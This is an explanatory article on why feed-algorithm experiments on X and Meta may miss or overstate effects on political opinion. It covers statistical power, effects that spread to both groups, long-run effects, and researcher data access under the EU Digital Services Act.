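Suppose Maya's feed fills with crime stories for two months. She may start to rank crime above health care but still want the same prison sentences and support the same party. Researchers would correctly find a large effect if they surveyed her about her priorities and no effect if they asked which party she supports.

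The 2023 experiment on X produced a similar split. The University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than a study of several weeks lasts. Feelings towards political opponents can change faster. In 2024, seeing more or fewer hostile posts for a week was enough to change them.

Research on factual beliefs also has limits. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined records of participants' online activity with two large panel surveys, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is weak evidence about policy attitudes, because people who agree on how a virus spreads can still disagree about closing schools. The ability to tell true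 from false can also stay the same while false beliefs grow. If a person's average belief in true claims rises from 70 to 80 out of 100 and their average belief in false ones rises from 40 to 50, the gap between the two stays at 30 points.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. Suppose Maya rates her support for a carbon tax at 80 out of 100 in January and again in June. Her feed may have had no influence, or it may have kept her rating at 80 when rising energy bills would otherwise have lowered it to 70. A control group can separate these explanations, but only if its members' opinions drift during the study. The feed may also have made her harder to persuade without changing her answer. Researchers would detect this only if they gave both groups evidence against the tax.

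Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a feed moves liberals 5 points to the left and an equal number of conservatives 5 points to the right, the average does not change, but the gap between the groups grows by 10 points. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their imitation of YouTube by analysing liberals and conservatives separately.

### How many people a study needs

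Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. An effect of 0.12 s.d. needs about 1,090 people per group. An effect of 0.05 s.d. needs about 6,270, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

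In the switch-on comparison on X, 580 people moved to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed on the chronological one. The smallest effect that groups of this size could reliably detect is

2.80 × √(1/580 + 1/626) = 0.16 s.d.

The published estimate for all policy and news attitudes combined was 0.12, smaller than the detectable effect calculated without statistical controls. Controls remove some of the ordinary variation between people. If they account for half of the variation in answers, a study needs half as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as party, age and education, and their 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.21 implies that this lowered the detectable effect to about 0.12.

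Asking the same question before the study usually improves precision most, because people's earlier answers predict their later ones. Gauthier and colleagues asked about party and feelings towards both parties in both surveys, which helps explain why their null result for partisanship and affective polarisation is so precise. They asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so their evidence of changed policy opinions is a difference between randomly assigned groups, and they have no record of how any individual's answers changed.

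The Meta experiments had far more participants. For the experiment that reduced like-minded content, the formula gives a detectable effect of about 0.037 s.d. without controls. Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019 for affective polarisation.

### Why a significant estimate can be too large

With the precision of Gauthier and colleagues' study, an estimate had to reach about 0.085 s.d. to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, only overestimates could be significant. The table shows what would happen if researchers ran the switch-on comparison many times.

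| True effect | Share of studies with a significant result | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s.d. | 21% | 0.11 s.d. |
| 0.08 s.d. | 45% | 0.12 s.d. |
| 0.12 s.d. | 80% | 0.14 s.d. |

A significant estimate of 0.12 s.d. would be unsurprising in any of these cases. The effect is unlikely to be pure chance (P = 0.004), but its true size could easily be half the published figure. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore plan for a smaller effect. Detecting an effect of 0.06 s.d. would require about 4,360 people per group, before adjusting for control variables.

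Differences between kinds of people are even harder to detect. If a study splits its sample into halves, such as Democrats and everyone else, and estimates the effect in each, the difference between the two estimates has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Detecting that difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A study that needs 1,090 people per group to find an average effect of 0.12 would need about 4,360 per group to find a difference of 0.12 between the halves. Most field experiments are therefore too small to show much about who is susceptible.

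### Weeks of treatment and years of use

A short experiment can miss an effect that builds slowly, even with a huge sample. Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.02 s.d. a year at a steady rate. After seven weeks the effect would be about 0.0027 s.d., and detecting it would take roughly 2.2 million people per group. After five years it would be 0.10 s.d., which a study with about 1,570 people per group could detect.

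Long studies lose participants. About a fifth left the X experiment in seven weeks, and at that rate 19 per cent of the original sample would remain after a year. Dropout usually slows once the least committed have gone, but a five-year trial would still lose many people, and some of those who stayed in the study would switch feeds or leave the platform.

As in the Meta experiments, the feed may also have changed long-standing users before the study began, and someone who already rates their warmth toward the other party at 5 out of 100 has almost no room to become colder. New users would be better participants, but most adults who want a Facebook account already have one, and those who join now may be unusual. Many newcomers to social media are teenagers, which raises ethical problems for an experiment on political opinion. Outside researchers would struggle to find people before their first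 session, though a company could assign feeds at random as people sign up.

### Effects that reach both groups

When researchers randomly assign individuals to chronological or algorithmic feeds, people with chronological feeds still read what people with algorithmic feeds post. Publishers and other posters can spread the algorithm's influence much further by writing whatever it ranks highly.

On a hypothetical site, 20 per cent of posts are angry and the algorithm gives each angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. Posters copy what gets seen, so each month's mix of new posts matches the previous month's mix of views. The angry share of new posts would rise to 27 per cent after one month, 36 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three.

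Researchers then assign some readers to a chronological feed, which shows posts without ranking them. In this feed, 46 per cent of posts are angry, compared with 56 per cent in the algorithmic feed, so the measured difference is 10 percentage points. But before ranking began, only 20 per cent of the posts readers saw were angry, so the algorithm's full effect on exposure is 36 points. If anger changes opinions, the experiment will not capture most of that change either.

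Economists call such platform-wide adjustments general equilibrium effects. Clementson (2026) focuses on them in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. Posters learn from it what spreads, and the content available to everyone gradually changes.

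He starts from two feed experiments, on Meta's platforms and on X, which found different effects on readers' attitudes. He argues that ranking changes the supply of posts, but neither experiment tested this. He also argues that weak or mixed persuasion results can coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information. The imaginary site shows that this is logically possible, but not that the risks are large, because the whole rise in the example comes from the assumption that posters copy whatever gets seen.

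Misleading thumbnails became widespread on YouTube while it ranked videos by clicks, which suggests that video makers respond to incentives. Stray and colleagues likewise expect producers to make content that strengthens whichever loops bring them attention. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model the loop between users' behaviour and ranking, and in their model boosting likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. But the model only shows what could happen under its assumptions, and the YouTube episode had no control group.

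A platform could test the argument by randomising posters instead of readers. It might give extra views to the calm posts of a random half of its posters and check whether they went on to write more of them. To measure effects on whole communities, it could assign feeds by town, though this costs power because people in the same town resemble each other. With 100 participants per town and 2 per cent of the variation in opinion lying between towns, the sample has to grow by a factor of

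1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

The number of people per group rises from 1,090 to about 3,250, or 33 towns. Even then, national newspapers and popular accounts publish to every town, so their response would still reach both groups.

### Moving algorithms and outside information

An algorithm can also change during a study, as Facebook's did in 2020. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but it becomes unclear what the researchers compared. Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.03 s.d. a week for three weeks, and then an update removes the effect. If none of the shift faded, a seven-week study would find 0.09 s.d., and the researchers might describe it as the effect of seven weeks on the feed. Gauthier and colleagues recorded samples of people's feeds only around the two surveys, so they could have missed a temporary change in between.

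People also learn about politics from television, friends and other sites, which limits how much any one feed can affect their beliefs. Suppose Facebook supplies a tenth of the political information Maya receives. If her feed lost as much like-minded content as the average treated feed in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the like-minded share of all her political information would fall by less than 2 percentage points. She might also make up for the loss elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this and could rule out a change larger than 0.07 standard deviations in people's reported use of like-minded outlets outside Facebook, though such reports can be inaccurate.

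A small effect in these experiments correctly shows what changing one feed would do, but not what would happen if every source a person used changed in the same way.

### What European law has opened so far

Researchers now depend more on companies' cooperation than they did a few years ago. According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*, X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Gauthier and colleagues write that working independently of X gave them a smaller sample than they could have had with the company's cooperation.

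Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers legal routes to data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guide, describes two:

- **Public data:** researchers apply directly to the platform for material that anyone can see, such as public posts.
- **Data the platform holds privately:** researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must also concern "systemic risk" in the EU, which includes harm to elections.

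The private-data route opened in October 2025. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data that month and being rejected in February on five of the seven criteria. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*. This route therefore could not have produced any study of feeds and belief by then.

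Some researchers have obtained public data from platforms, but their success varies by company. Bruns reported in March that X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters, based on a tracker that relies on researchers' own reports. In February a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group, access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). Public posts can show what people wrote before an election, but not which posts a particular person saw or what they came to think.

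Platforms' private data could fill part of that gap. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests, in which a company gives random groups of users different versions of a feature. Because the groups are random, the results could show how a ranking change affected exposure and engagement. They would show an effect on belief only if the company had also surveyed the users in each group. Researchers who wanted to follow the same people across several platforms would have to apply to each platform separately for data.
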